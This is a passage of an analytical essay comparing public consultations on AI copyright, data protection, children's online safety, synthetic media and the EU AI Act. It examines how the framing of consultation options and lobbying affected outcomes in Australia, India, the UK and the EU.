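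Many readers took the question for a proposal, although the commission had said only that it was considering the idea. On the day of publication, the recording industry's association, ARIA (2025), rejected a "proposal" for a new exception. Digital Policy Alert, a neutral tracker, used the same word in *Productivity Commission opened consultation on interim report harnessing data and digital technology*. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a "furore" among news publishers and the creative industries.

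The consultation closed on 15 September. On 26 October Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025). The commission's final report came nearly eight weeks later, so it can't have caused the refusal. By then the commission favoured waiting and monitoring, according to the law firm Ashurst. In a passage of the report quoted by ARIA, the commission credits licensing with giving people more reason to create new works.

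From October to December 2025, the Attorney-General's Department then consulted a smaller group, its Copyright and AI Reference Group, on three issues: licensing, the status of works made with AI, and cheaper ways to enforce copyright, according to IP Australia's *Key copyright policy priorities*. The licensing options were existing law, a statutory licence, or a framework for extended collective licensing, and no longer included a copyright exception.

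Copyright Agency's *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025) shows how a consultation's treatment of the "do nothing" option can affect an answer. The agency, which collects fees for writers, publishers and artists, understood that keeping existing law was "a genuine option" and supported it on the grounds that nobody had shown a licensing need that the market could not meet. British ministers, by contrast, had written that the status quo "cannot continue".

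The agency also explained how statutory licences work in practice. Australian schools already have one, which lets teachers copy a worksheet without tracing its owner and gives the owner a share of what schools pay. Commercial deals now cover most activities that such licences allow, but negotiators know which terms will apply if talks fail. A statutory licence can therefore influence prices even when nobody uses it, much as the fall-back budget does in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The terms can also go out of date, and the agency complained that old caps still limit what radio stations pay for recordings.

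### The return of the opt-out

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia AI copyright fight* that in July 2026 AI companies were offering to build data centres in Australia in return for looser copyright rules, and that the governing Labor party was divided. Anthropic planned to invest $21.6bn, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). That month Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that no company should train AI on Australian works "without the artist's control", according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). The law firm Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* listed three models then under consideration: statutory licensing, collective licensing and voluntary schemes.

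On 15 September 2026, independent Australian senator David Pocock tabled confidential slides from the government's consultation, titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two models. In the first, an AI company that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any unprotected Australian material. In the second, it would sign deals with collecting societies, which could also license the work of non-members in the same industry. In both, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work.

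The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called this an exception "with an opt-out bolted on". More than sixty organisations from several countries also called the proposals an exception "in all but name" in an open letter to Albanese, published by the News Media Alliance (2026).

The accusation fits some creators better than others. Under the British opt-out, a developer could have trained for free on the work of a freelance photographer who belonged to no collecting society and had not protected any pictures. The first Australian model would allow the same once the developer had paid enough other people. Under the second, somebody would license the pictures on the photographer's behalf, so the photographer might be paid something. A large publisher would probably be paid under either model. Ministers had ruled out an exception by name, but they could still adopt something that many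 right holders would experience as one.

The disagreement continued through the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for looser copyright law. The national broadcaster, the ABC, told a parliamentary inquiry that copyright was "completely adequate", according to Reuters' *Australia’s ABC rejects AI copyright carveout, believes already been scraped* (2026). In November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creators and media businesses, complained that ministers had released no legislative text. The coalition understood the options to be statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas.

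*AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) reports that on 24 November a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid when AI is trained on their work. The committee did not specify a mechanism, and Bansal notes that it wanted both stronger copyright and continued AI investment. Ministers expect to publish a draft law in early 2027.

### One model in India

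In December 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper in which an expert committee recommended a single model, a mandatory licence. Developers would not need permission to train on works they could lawfully access, and right holders could not opt out. In return, developers would pay royalties once they earned money from their systems. One non-profit body would collect the royalties and distribute them, and a government-appointed committee would set the rates.

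The committee rejected a free exception because it would leave creators unpaid, and an opt-out because small creators often would not know about it or could not enforce it. It thought voluntary licensing would be slow and expensive, particularly for startups. Respondents therefore had an outline of the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them, which the UK Supreme Court said Haringey council should have provided in its own consultation. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and argued for an exception with an opt-out.

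Officials extended the original 30-day deadline, and comments closed in February 2026. The model had drawbacks for both developers, who would have to pay, and right holders, who would lose the power to refuse. But anyone who preferred another policy had to argue against a finished design. If the final rule is close to the working paper, that could also be because the committee, which had already heard from industry, anticipated opinion well.

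### The European Union's existing opt-out

A 2019 directive lets anyone in the European Union mine works to which they have lawful access, unless the right holder has opted out by reserving that right. Research organisations and cultural institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, with no opt-out. In European debates about opt-outs, "do nothing" therefore means keeping the existing opt-out.

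In autumn 2026 the European Commission ran its *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*. Like other targeted consultations, it was meant for groups with a particular stake or expertise. After questions identifying the respondent, the questionnaire covered generative AI, licensing and enforcement, AI imitations of performers, online piracy of time-sensitive content, recordings by non-EU nationals, and research. It combined tick-box questions and rating grids with many free-text boxes, so respondents could explain a position that the listed answers didn't fit.

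This range of subjects could affect the outcome as much as the wording of any question. A sports broadcaster may care little about AI training but want action against pirated live matches. If the Commission puts both into one proposal, the broadcaster has a reason to support all of it. The agenda-setting models predict that a proposer gains from combining issues this way.

The existing law also affects what people ask for. *Key Issues* (2026), by Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes free copyright licences, says that there is no agreed standard for opt-outs and that developers do not respect the existing tools. It calls for a common standard and an EU registry. The organisations that wrote to Albanese also think European opt-outs have failed, but they conclude that Australia should not have one, and they consider registries burdensome.

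### Comparing the consultations

| Consultation | Form | Options offered | Preference stated | Responses | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2009 | Open questions and public meetings | None | No, but people knew the 2008 bill | More than 8,000, most against a wide ban on breaking digital locks | Wide ban became law in 2012 |
| United States, 2023 | 34 open questions | No list; questions on several kinds of licence | No | More than 10,000 | Advisory report in 2025 opposed opt-outs |
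| Australia, August to September 2025 | Interim report with questions | No change, easier licensing, or an exception | No, but many readers saw one | Strong opposition from music and publishing | Government ruled out an exception |
| Australia, from October 2025 | Paper for a reference group, then confidential slides | Existing law, statutory licence or extended collective licensing; later, two models with opt-outs | None announced | Right holders defended existing law; AI firms wanted looser rules | Draft law expected in early 2027 |
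| India, December 2025 to February 2026 | Working paper | One recommended model, with reasons for rejecting others | Yes | Technology industry association dissented | Comments closed in February 2026 |
| European Union, autumn 2026 | Targeted questionnaire | Questions on six subjects | "Potential" initiative | Creative Commons wants a standard for opt-outs | Consultation held in autumn 2026 |

The fourth column is hard to fill in because Canadians inferred a preference from an old bill, and Australians inferred one from a question the commission asked and later from leaked slides. Australian right holders mobilised within a day of the question. A government that names no preferred option can therefore still provoke the kind of opposition that Lisa Nandy and Liz Kendall blamed on the British government's preferred model.

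A government can also be hard to persuade when it hasn't stated a preference. Canadian ministers stated none and kept the rule that most respondents opposed, while British ministers stated a preference and then dropped it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if stating a preference made a government harder to persuade.

Who objected may matter more. In Canada the opposition came mainly from individuals, while record companies and film studios wanted the wide ban. In the UK in 2025, and in Australia that October, organised right holders led the opposition to an exception. Policy moved towards what organised right holders wanted in all three cases, and their wishes explain the results at least as well as the stated preferences do. India's model fits this pattern less well, because it would take away right holders' right to refuse.

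These cases can't show whether the framing of consultation options shaped the outcomes, because the countries differ in too many other ways. American judges can decide whether training is fair use without new legislation, whereas Australian developers have no comparable defence and need a licence or a new law. India and the European Union started from different legal positions. Canada faced pressure from its largest trading partner. The letter to Albanese cites Australia's free trade agreement with the United States as a reason to reject the opt-out plans, so trade obligations gave right holders an argument in that dispute.

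The cases also influence one another. British, European and American associations signed the letter to Albanese, and their campaigns against opt-outs had already succeeded in Britain. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) presented the leaked plan as a repeat of the British one. Australian ministers had watched the British dispute before they refused an exception. So even if five governments all retreated after naming a preference, their retreats would not be five independent tests.

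Comparing one country over time holds more of these differences constant. Between October 2025 and September 2026, Australia had the same governing party, the same copyright law and largely the same lobby groups, yet opt-outs went from excluded to under discussion. The Digital Creators Coalition saw "no material change of fact" to justify this. But AI companies had by then tied billions of dollars of investment to the issue, which made leaving the law alone look more expensive to ministers. If the 2027 draft keeps the opt-out despite the reaction to the slides, the investment offers probably outweighed the replies. If ministers drop it, it will be hard to tell whether the reason was the leak and the campaign that followed or a change in what the companies were willing to offer.

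## Data protection and online safety consultations

Rules on personal data and online safety affect nearly everyone, so consultations about them can draw a wider mix of respondents than the copyright disputes did. The results have been harder to predict. One British government pressed ahead with two data protection changes that most respondents opposed, and a later government abandoned both. Another British consultation ended in a social media ban for under-16s that the press had expected ministers to avoid. In India, officials dropped the most disputed number in their draft and added deadlines without giving anyone a chance to comment on them.

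### The UK's "Data: a new direction"

When the UK left the European Union, it kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in domestic law. In September 2021 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a ten-week consultation on changing it. The ministerial announcement, UK Parliament's *Data* (2021), spoke of "a bold new data regime outside of the EU". The paper covered dozens of ideas, and four of them would have removed or weakened familiar protections:

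- Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who monitors whether they follow the law and must be free to act independently.
- Organisations must carry out an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, before they use personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk.
- Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan, that a computer makes without human involvement.
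- Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, usually for free. Before 2018 organisations could charge a small fee.

The TUC (2021), the federation of British trade unions, reproduced the questions in its reply. Each asked people how strongly they agreed with a proposal or statement, on a five-point scale, and invited them to explain. The table lists the questions alongside the balance of responses and the decisions in the UK government's *Data* (2022), and the law after the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

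| Idea | What people could agree or disagree with | Balance of responses | Decision in June 2022 | Law after the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End mandatory data protection officers | Removing the requirement | Majority disagreed | Go ahead, and make a senior manager responsible instead | Officers still mandatory |
| End mandatory impact assessments | Removing the requirement | Majority disagreed | Go ahead, and require more flexible risk assessment | Assessments still mandatory |
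| Repeal Article 22 | A taskforce's recommendation to remove it | Vast majority opposed | Keep it, but rewrite it as a right to safeguards | Replaced by a narrower restriction, with safeguards in all cases |
| Charge for access requests | That there is "a case for" a small nominal fee | Majority disagreed | Drop the idea | Still usually free |

In June 2022 the government followed its own proposal in two rows, the respondents on the access fee, and neither on Article 22. After the 2025 Act, the law matches what most respondents wanted in three rows and lies between their view and the original proposal on Article 22.

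Respondents who defended Article 22 mainly wanted to keep the right to have a person review an automated decision, and the Act preserves it. Organisations must also tell people about such decisions and let them contest the result. But Article 22 allowed these decisions only if the person had explicitly consented, a contract made them necessary or another law authorised them. Since February 2026, similar restrictions have applied mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An online lender can therefore let software refuse applicants without meeting any of the old conditions, as long as it offers the safeguards.

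Officials had asked about repeal without committing to it, and attributed the idea to the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform. The Open Data Institute's *UK data protection reform proposals* (2021), a guide that matches each proposal to its questions, records that the government was "seeking further evidence" on repeal and making no proposals yet. Asking about full repeal first makes a later decision to narrow the article look moderate, as in the experiments on middle options. Nothing published shows that officials planned this.

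### Why the government overrode the majority

The government received 2,924 responses. Officials wrote that the agreement scores were useful but "not necessarily the best basis for assessing the robustness of the proposals", because they did not show people's reasons. They relied on the written arguments instead, as the FCC did when it gave no weight to bare statements of opinion on net neutrality. They published the balance of opinion mostly in words, such as "the majority" and "around a third", rather than percentages.

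The government argued that a senior person would do more than a data protection officer to spread good practice through an organisation, and that organisations could keep their officers if they wished. It cited respondents who said impact assessments duplicated other risk analysis. Organisations would still have to identify and manage risks, but could choose how.

The mix of respondents gives some support to this caution about the scores. Most respondents disagreed that the rules on showing compliance should be less prescriptive and more risk-based, but most of the organisations that responded agreed. CEDPO (2021), a European confederation of data protection organisations, commented only on the proposal to abolish the officers' role. Open Rights Group, the campaign group that published *Data*, offered model answers to the consultation, and Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, adapted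 its answer on Article 22 from the group's briefing. The government did not say how many replies drew on templates.

The government also dropped a proposal to let organisations offer the regulator a plan to fix a breach of the law, although about half of respondents supported it and only a third opposed it. It did so partly because smaller organisations might struggle to use such plans. Most respondents opposed relaxing the duty to tell people about new research uses of their data, but the government went ahead with a limited exemption. The wording does not explain the opposition either. Schuman and Presser found that people tend to agree with statements in surveys, so the format should have increased support for the government's proposals.

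The framing may have done more to limit which reforms people could rate. At a meeting described in Open Rights Group's *PCAG ORG consultation roundtable*, participants felt that the proposals mostly treated data protection as a burden on organisations and paid too little attention to the harm it prevents. The TUC wanted stronger rights, including a personal explanation of any high-risk automated decision at work and a register of such systems, kept by each employer and open to staff and job applicants. It could propose these because the consultation paper included an open question about legal changes to improve public scrutiny of automated decisions. But the agreement-scale questions on this subject covered only whether to clarify Article 22, whether it was "future-proofed" and whether to remove it. The government put off the question of explanations until a planned white paper on AI.

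### Complaints about the process

The government announced a data reform bill in May 2022, before it had published its response to the consultation. In June more than thirty groups wrote to the minister in charge, Nadine Dorries. According to Open Rights Group's *Open Letter to the DCMS* (2022), the department had invited a limited number of parties to continue discussions after the consultation closed but had turned down meetings with a wide range of civil society organisations. The groups also alleged that the department had broken the government's code on consultation by neglecting people whom the changes would affect most. Tech Monitor reported that Open Rights Group's director, Jim Killock, called the process "rigged".

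The department denied this. A spokesman said it had engaged with civil society and that anyone could have replied online. Its response, published the same month, mentions more than 40 roundtables during the consultation, some with consumer rights groups. But the complaint was mainly about meetings after the deadline, when officials were choosing which proposals to keep. Nobody outside the department knows what the invited parties said or whether it changed anything.

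Ministers announced in January 2022, about ten weeks after the consultation closed, that they would legislate. This suggests they had decided on reform before they finished considering the replies, though they still dropped several proposals.

### Why the law ended up close to where it began

The plans for officers and impact assessments never took effect. The government's bill went through two versions, and the second fell when Parliament dissolved for the July 2024 election. The new Labour government kept much of the bill but left both duties unchanged, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

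The law firm Linklaters gives three reasons for the retreat. Ministers no longer needed reforms to show the benefits of Brexit. They also worried about the EU's decision that British law protects data adequately, which lets European firms send personal data to the UK freely. Most importantly, in the firm's view, businesses had little interest in radical change, because most wanted to follow one set of procedures in the UK and the EU.

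The EU therefore had something close to the outside veto in the formal models, because it could make any large departure from existing law expensive even though it had no vote on British bills. Respondents had warned of the risk to data flows, and most organisations had said they would probably keep a data protection officer even if the law no longer required one. Ministers knew this in 2022 and went ahead anyway, so the replies alone are unlikely to explain why a different government dropped the plans.

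### Children and social media

In March 2026 the British government opened a consultation on children's lives online. Its *Growing up in the online world* lists the measures under consideration: a minimum age for social media, limits on features such as infinite scrolling, a higher age for consenting to the use of personal data, better age checks, firmer rules on phones in schools, and more help for parents. Ministers could adopt as many of these as they liked, whereas the copyright options were alternatives to one another.

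Ministers presented a social media ban for under-16s as an open question. At the launch, the UK government noted that many parents wanted a ban and that children's charities feared it would push children towards less regulated sites. It said the consultation "looks beyond a ban". A lawyer at Pinsent Masons welcomed the range of options. As the consultation closed on 26 May, City AM's *Starmer prepares child social media curbs as pressure mounts on addictive apps* reported that ministers were expected to target platform design and avoid a blanket ban.

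The decision to act looked firmer. In February Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had announced powers to introduce measures after the consultation without a new Act for each one, and the government promised "swift action".

Ministers announced the ban on 15 June, twenty days after the consultation closed. It will stop social media companies offering their services to under-16s (DSIT, *Growing up in the online world*, 2026). Ministers intend to follow the Australian model, which covers platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube but exempts messaging apps. Other services, including games, will have to restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers. In July ministers added default settings for 16- and 17-year-olds (DSIT, 2026). Platforms must by default block access from midnight to 6am and switch off autoplay and personalised feeds, but users can change this. The government planned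 to put the first regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026 and bring the ban into effect in spring 2027.

All the main decisions came from the published list, as the agenda-setting models predict. This is weak evidence for the models, because the list was broad enough to cover almost any outcome.

DSIT counted 116,211 participants, including more than 54,000 parents, 14,000 children and 600 organisations. The total combines people who chose to reply with people in nationally representative polls, so it doesn't measure either group alone. Parents and children answered separate questionnaires, which makes the disagreement between them easy to see.

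| View | Parents | Children and young people |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits of social media outweigh the risks | 11% | 40% |
| Support a minimum age of 16 for social media | 90% (16 or higher) | 19% (for all platforms) |

Officials described the children's answers differently in two places. In the progress statement, DSIT reported the 19% alongside the 66% who supported age limits on at least some platforms. On its summary page, the UK government said that 9 in 10 parents backed a ban and two-thirds of young people wanted under-16s kept off "at least some" platforms. Both statements are accurate, but the second makes parents' and children's views sound much closer than they were.

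Ministers cited the parents' figure prominently in their reasons. DSIT called it "significant", whereas officials in 2022 had warned against relying on such scores. The two responses came from different governments, and each government used the numbers in a way that suited its decision.

The evidence on harm was less one-sided than the replies. DSIT's academic panel took the preliminary view that average effects on young people were small, but that some faced known harms and that features promoting excessive use were a credible concern. Ministers argued that companies had had many chances to improve and that a clear age limit would support parents and change social norms. They acknowledged concerns that many Australian children had kept their accounts despite the ban there. DESIblitz reported that Starmer described the choice as a personal and political judgment. His description is probably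 fair, since neither the panel's findings nor the children's answers clearly supported a full ban.

### India's rules on synthetic media

In October 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published draft rules on synthetic media, meaning images, video and audio that software has created or altered to look or sound real. The draft required a visible label covering at least 10% of the picture and, for audio, an audible label during the first 10% of the recording. The ministry gave the public about two weeks to comment, then extended the deadline by a week.

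Technology companies objected that a fixed size was impractical. The ministry dropped the 10% minimum from its final rules, issued in February 2026. The rules require platforms to make the label prominent and exempt routine editing. If the 10% figure had acted as an anchor, the ministry would more likely have settled on a smaller percentage. The companies' firm views and technical knowledge may have weakened any anchoring effect. The ministry may also have proposed more than it expected to keep.

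The final rules also contained duties that had not appeared in the draft. The ministry cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after a court order or official notice from 36 hours to three, and shortened the deadlines for handling users' complaints. The three-hour limit applies to all unlawful content, whether or not it is synthetic, so it reaches well beyond the subject of the consultation.

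Respondents therefore won on the number in the draft label rule but had no chance to comment on the deadline, which may matter more. A platform could have told the ministry how many staff it would need to check a disputed order at night, or how often it would delete lawful posts to be safe. An American court might have ordered a new round of comments on the deadline, as in the chocolate makers' case. A study that tracked only the label rule from draft to final text would count the case as a clear success for commenters.

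### The European Union's digital omnibus

In September 2025, the European Commission opened a four-week call for evidence on its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The Commission described the aim as simplification and named five areas: data sharing, cookies, cybersecurity incident reporting, the AI Act, and digital identity.

The Commission had already defined the problem as unnecessary cost and overlap, although a call for evidence usually leaves that definition open. A patients' group that thought companies were misusing health data could still say so in the free-text box. But officials had asked for ways to reduce burdens, so a request for stricter rules or better enforcement did not answer their question.

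The Commission published its proposals in November, about five weeks after the call closed. They went further than the call's five areas had suggested. One would change the GDPR's definition of personal data, and so which information the law protects. Another would confirm that companies can rely on "legitimate interests" when they use personal data to develop AI. Privacy groups, including Austria's noyb, accused the Commission of rewriting basic principles of data protection in the name of simplification.

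The Commission replied that the changes were targeted and would not lower protection. It presented the new definition as a clarification based on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice and considered a full impact assessment unnecessary. It also pointed to earlier consultations in 2025 on data, cybersecurity and AI, and to its meetings with companies and civil society. People could comment again on the published proposals.

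This defence is reasonable for cookies and incident reporting, because the call for evidence named both, but it is weaker for the definition of personal data. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, arguing that it went well beyond a technical change or a restatement of the court's rulings. If the call had mentioned the definition, the authorities could have raised this objection before the Commission drafted its text.

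## Consultations on AI regulation and the most capable models

The digital omnibus would amend the EU's AI Act, which began with a consultation. In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper, a document that sets out ideas for a law before officials draft it, and took comments until 14 June. The Commission proposed binding requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, and much of the Act still depends on that category. Politicians added the rules for the most capable models later, during negotiations.

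### Limiting the rules to high-risk uses

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) presented options for a legal framework with "a particular focus on high-risk applications". An AI system would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector, such as healthcare or transport, and its particular use were risky. A hospital's appointment software would meet the first condition but probably not the second. The Scottish Government, in *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, found this test clear but warned that its simplicity might cause difficulties with complex uses.

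The Commission received more than 1,200 responses, about a third from individual citizens and nearly 30% from companies and business associations. Science|Business, a news service that covers research policy, reported that 42% of respondents backed new legislation and that a slim majority of companies wanted it for high-risk uses. About a third preferred to change existing laws.

Opinion was also split on how far new rules should reach. Wahl's *Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper* found that 42.5% favoured limiting them to high-risk uses and 30.6% were sceptical of this. The Commission's approach therefore had more supporters than sceptics, but not a majority. Officials had asked whether respondents agreed with the limit. Schuman and Presser's experiments suggest that this format inflates agreement, so real support may have been a little lower.

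Officials did not ask about duties on developers of general-purpose models, partly because of the timing. OpenAI first offered outside developers access to GPT-3, an early language model of this kind, three days before the consultation closed.

### The options in the 2021 impact assessment

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, along with an impact assessment that compared five options with a baseline of no new EU law.

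| Option | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary EU label for trustworthy AI |
| 2 | Pass separate laws for particular problems as they arise |
| 3 | Pass one law with binding duties for high-risk uses |
| 3+ (preferred) | Add voluntary codes of conduct for other AI to option 3 |
| 4 | Pass one law with the same binding duties for all AI, whatever the risk |

The preferred option was a moderate version of a single law, listed between a voluntary scheme and a law covering all AI systems, even spam filters (option 4), so the compromise effect would favour it. But few people would have chosen option 4 even if officials had listed it alone, and leaving it out would have hidden the 30.6% who doubted that the rules should be limited in scope.

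The baseline, with no new EU law, looked unattractive. Officials expected member states to pass conflicting national laws, which could cost companies at least as much as an EU law. They also thought a public backlash against unregulated AI might leave the market smaller than forecast. However, they did not subtract the cost of those national laws from their estimate of the Act's cost, which would have made the Act look cheaper.

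The cost estimate depended on officials' judgement of what companies already do. They put the maximum cost of the duties on data, documentation and information at around €10,000 for each high-risk system, or €6,000 to €7,000 after allowing for normal practice, compared with an average development cost of €170,000. They listed a further €10,733 for accuracy and robustness separately because they reasoned that only companies with poor procedures would have to pay it. Including it roughly doubles the maximum to about €21,500, or nearly 13% of the development cost. The lower figure is more accurate for companies that already test their products properly.

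Officials also dropped the idea of a voluntary label for AI that was not high-risk. In the consultation, 50.5% of respondents had found such a label useful, while 34% disagreed. Officials chose codes of conduct instead, and these are in the final Act.

### What came from outside the list

Officials wrote in the impact assessment that they had discarded no options at the outset. But they had rejected many choices within those options, and several came back in some form after the European Parliament and the Council began amending the proposal.

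| Policy | White paper, 2020 | Impact assessment, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for high-risk uses | Proposed | Preferred | Included |
| High risk defined by sector and use | Proposed | Replaced with a list of uses | List of uses |
| Developers judge whether their own system is high-risk | Not proposed | Rejected | Allowed as an exception for some listed uses |
| Ban on predictive policing | Not proposed | Rejected | Partial ban |
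| Separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Not proposed | Rejected | Required of some organisations that use high-risk AI |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Not proposed | Not considered | Included |

The Act therefore took its structure from the Commission's list, while most of the additions came from people who could amend the Act. This fits the fourth prediction of the agenda-setting models, that a proposer has less power when somebody else can write an alternative. The survival of the high-risk approach is weaker evidence, because the Commission may have correctly judged what member states and Parliament would accept.

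Amendments do not always take a law far from the original proposal, as the rules on facial recognition show. In the white paper consultation, 28.1% of respondents said that remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, should never be allowed in public places. Officials considered a complete ban but instead proposed restrictions with exceptions for the police. Parliament voted in 2023 to ban live use in public entirely, but the final Act includes police exceptions because national governments insisted on them.

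Duties on general-purpose models took longer to appear. National governments added provisions on them to the Council's position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Parliament wrote its own version in June 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The next month, negotiators agreed that all developers of general-purpose models must document them and respect copyright, and that developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks.

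The negotiators presumed that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplications) to train it. The Commission can change this threshold later. The public had a say on the definition of high-risk software for hospitals and employers, but the Commission had not consulted it on the threshold, which determines which frontier developers face the strictest rules.

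### From 10²² to 10²³

The Act left open the lower threshold at which a model counts as general-purpose. Its definition refers to "significant generality", and its preamble suggests that a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on "a large amount of data". Developers needed to know how much data that meant, but the Act does not specify an amount.

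In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the EU AI Office proposed in April 2025 to presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if its training took more than 10²² operations. The office called this a "preliminary approach" and gave respondents until 22 May to comment. It acknowledged that computing power is an imperfect measure of ability, but thought that tests of ability were too immature and that small companies needed something easy to check.

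The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, raised the threshold tenfold, to 10²³, and changed which kinds of model the presumption covers. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the final version applies to models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. Language can include speech, whereas in the draft officials had given a speech model as an example of one outside the presumption.

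The Commission gave nearly the same reason for both numbers. In April officials wrote that developers typically use about 10²² operations to train a model with a billion parameters. In July the Commission gave 10²³ as the approximate amount for a model of the same size trained on a large amount of data. The two figures therefore imply different amounts of training data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the data. By that rule, 10²² operations would train a billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens, and 10²³ on about 17 trillion. By 2025 developers were training small models on many trillions of tokens, so the higher figure was closer to current practice.

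The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the changes between the draft and final text as an interesting evolution in the Commission's position. The Commission justified the new threshold by citing current training practice and did not credit any respondent, so it is unclear who persuaded it. Makers of small models had an obvious reason to ask for a higher figure. Banks also had an interest, because a company that adapts somebody else's model can take on a developer's duties, and the Association for Financial Markets in Europe submitted a *Consultation Response* (2025).

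The rule on adapted models may matter more to such companies than the headline figure. In the draft, officials treated a developer's modification of its own model as a new model if it took more than a third of the computing power in the relevant threshold, or about 3 × 10²¹ operations at the lower level. Under the final guidelines, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies another's model should compare the computing power it used with a third of what the original model took. It uses the thresholds instead only if it cannot know or estimate the original model's figure.

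Suppose a bank uses 10²² operations to adapt a model whose training took 10²⁴. That is more than three times the limit under the draft's measure for developers, but about 3% of the limit under the final measure. The limit was still one third after the consultation, but one third of a different quantity, so a comparison of the two texts that looked only for "one third" would miss the change.

It is hard to say whether the first figure acted as an anchor. The Commission would have been unlikely to raise it tenfold if officials were fixated on 10²². But 10²³ is still a hundred times lower than the systemic-risk threshold, and the Commission kept computing power as the measure. The billion parameters in the Act's preamble probably constrained both figures more than the consultation draft did. If so, the anchor was a number legislators chose before officials wrote the consultation.

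### Outside testing in the Code of Practice

The Act sets general duties on systemic risk, so it provides for a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, appointed independent experts to write the code. They started from a consultation in summer 2024, then published drafts in November, December and March before the final version in July 2025. By the AI Office's count, more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed.

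Outside testing was one of the most contested duties. The Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but its preamble leaves open whether they do this themselves or bring in outsiders, and the drafters wanted a stricter requirement.

| Version | What it asked of developers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Testing by outside experts, as part of a draft that still contained many open questions |
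| March 2025 | An independent outside assessment of systemic risks before release, with an exemption for models similar to ones already shown to be safe |
| July 2025 | Outside evaluators who test the model, with the same kind of exemption and another for developers who search early but cannot find qualified evaluators |

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected to the March version, arguing that the Act did not require outside risk assessments. The drafters kept the duty but narrowed it from assessing risks to testing the model. A developer may also go ahead without outside evaluators after, for example, advertising for them for 20 working days, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

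The companies had more power here than respondents to an ordinary consultation. Signing was voluntary, so the drafters needed a text that the main developers would accept. This put the developers in the position of the voter in Romer and Rosenthal's model, with the fall-back of refusing to sign and showing compliance in some other way. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. A stricter duty on outside testing might have led some signatories to refuse.

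The lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had a different explanation for changes in the code. They complained in 2025 that developers had met the drafters in dedicated workshops, while most other participants had less direct access. Developers also knew the most about how testing works in practice, so their influence could reflect expertise as well as access. Comparing the successive drafts shows which duties changed, but not which conversations led to the changes.

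### Australia's list without "do nothing"

Australia's government asked a broad question about AI rules in 2023 and a much narrower one the following year. In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. These were duties on testing, transparency and accountability that developers and the organisations using their systems would have to meet. The department offered three ways to make them law:

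- A sector-by-sector approach would write the guardrails into existing laws, such as the one on medical devices.
- A framework law would define the guardrails once, and other laws would then refer to it.
- An Australian AI Act would contain the definitions, the guardrails and the means of enforcing them.

Officials did not offer the option of making no new rules. They discussed existing law mainly to list its weaknesses, and wrote that the system was "not fit for purpose to respond to the distinct risks that AI poses". They asked which of the three options would work best, whether the options had any further limitations, and where existing law had gaps. Anyone who thought existing law was good enough had to reject the premise of the questions.

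Officials had some grounds for the premise. They reported a broad consensus in the 2023 consultation that voluntary commitments were insufficient, and they did not want to reopen a settled question. They also described the three options in a more balanced way than the British copyright paper did. They said the sector-by-sector approach would build on laws businesses already knew and avoid some duplication, but would probably be slow and leave gaps between sectors.

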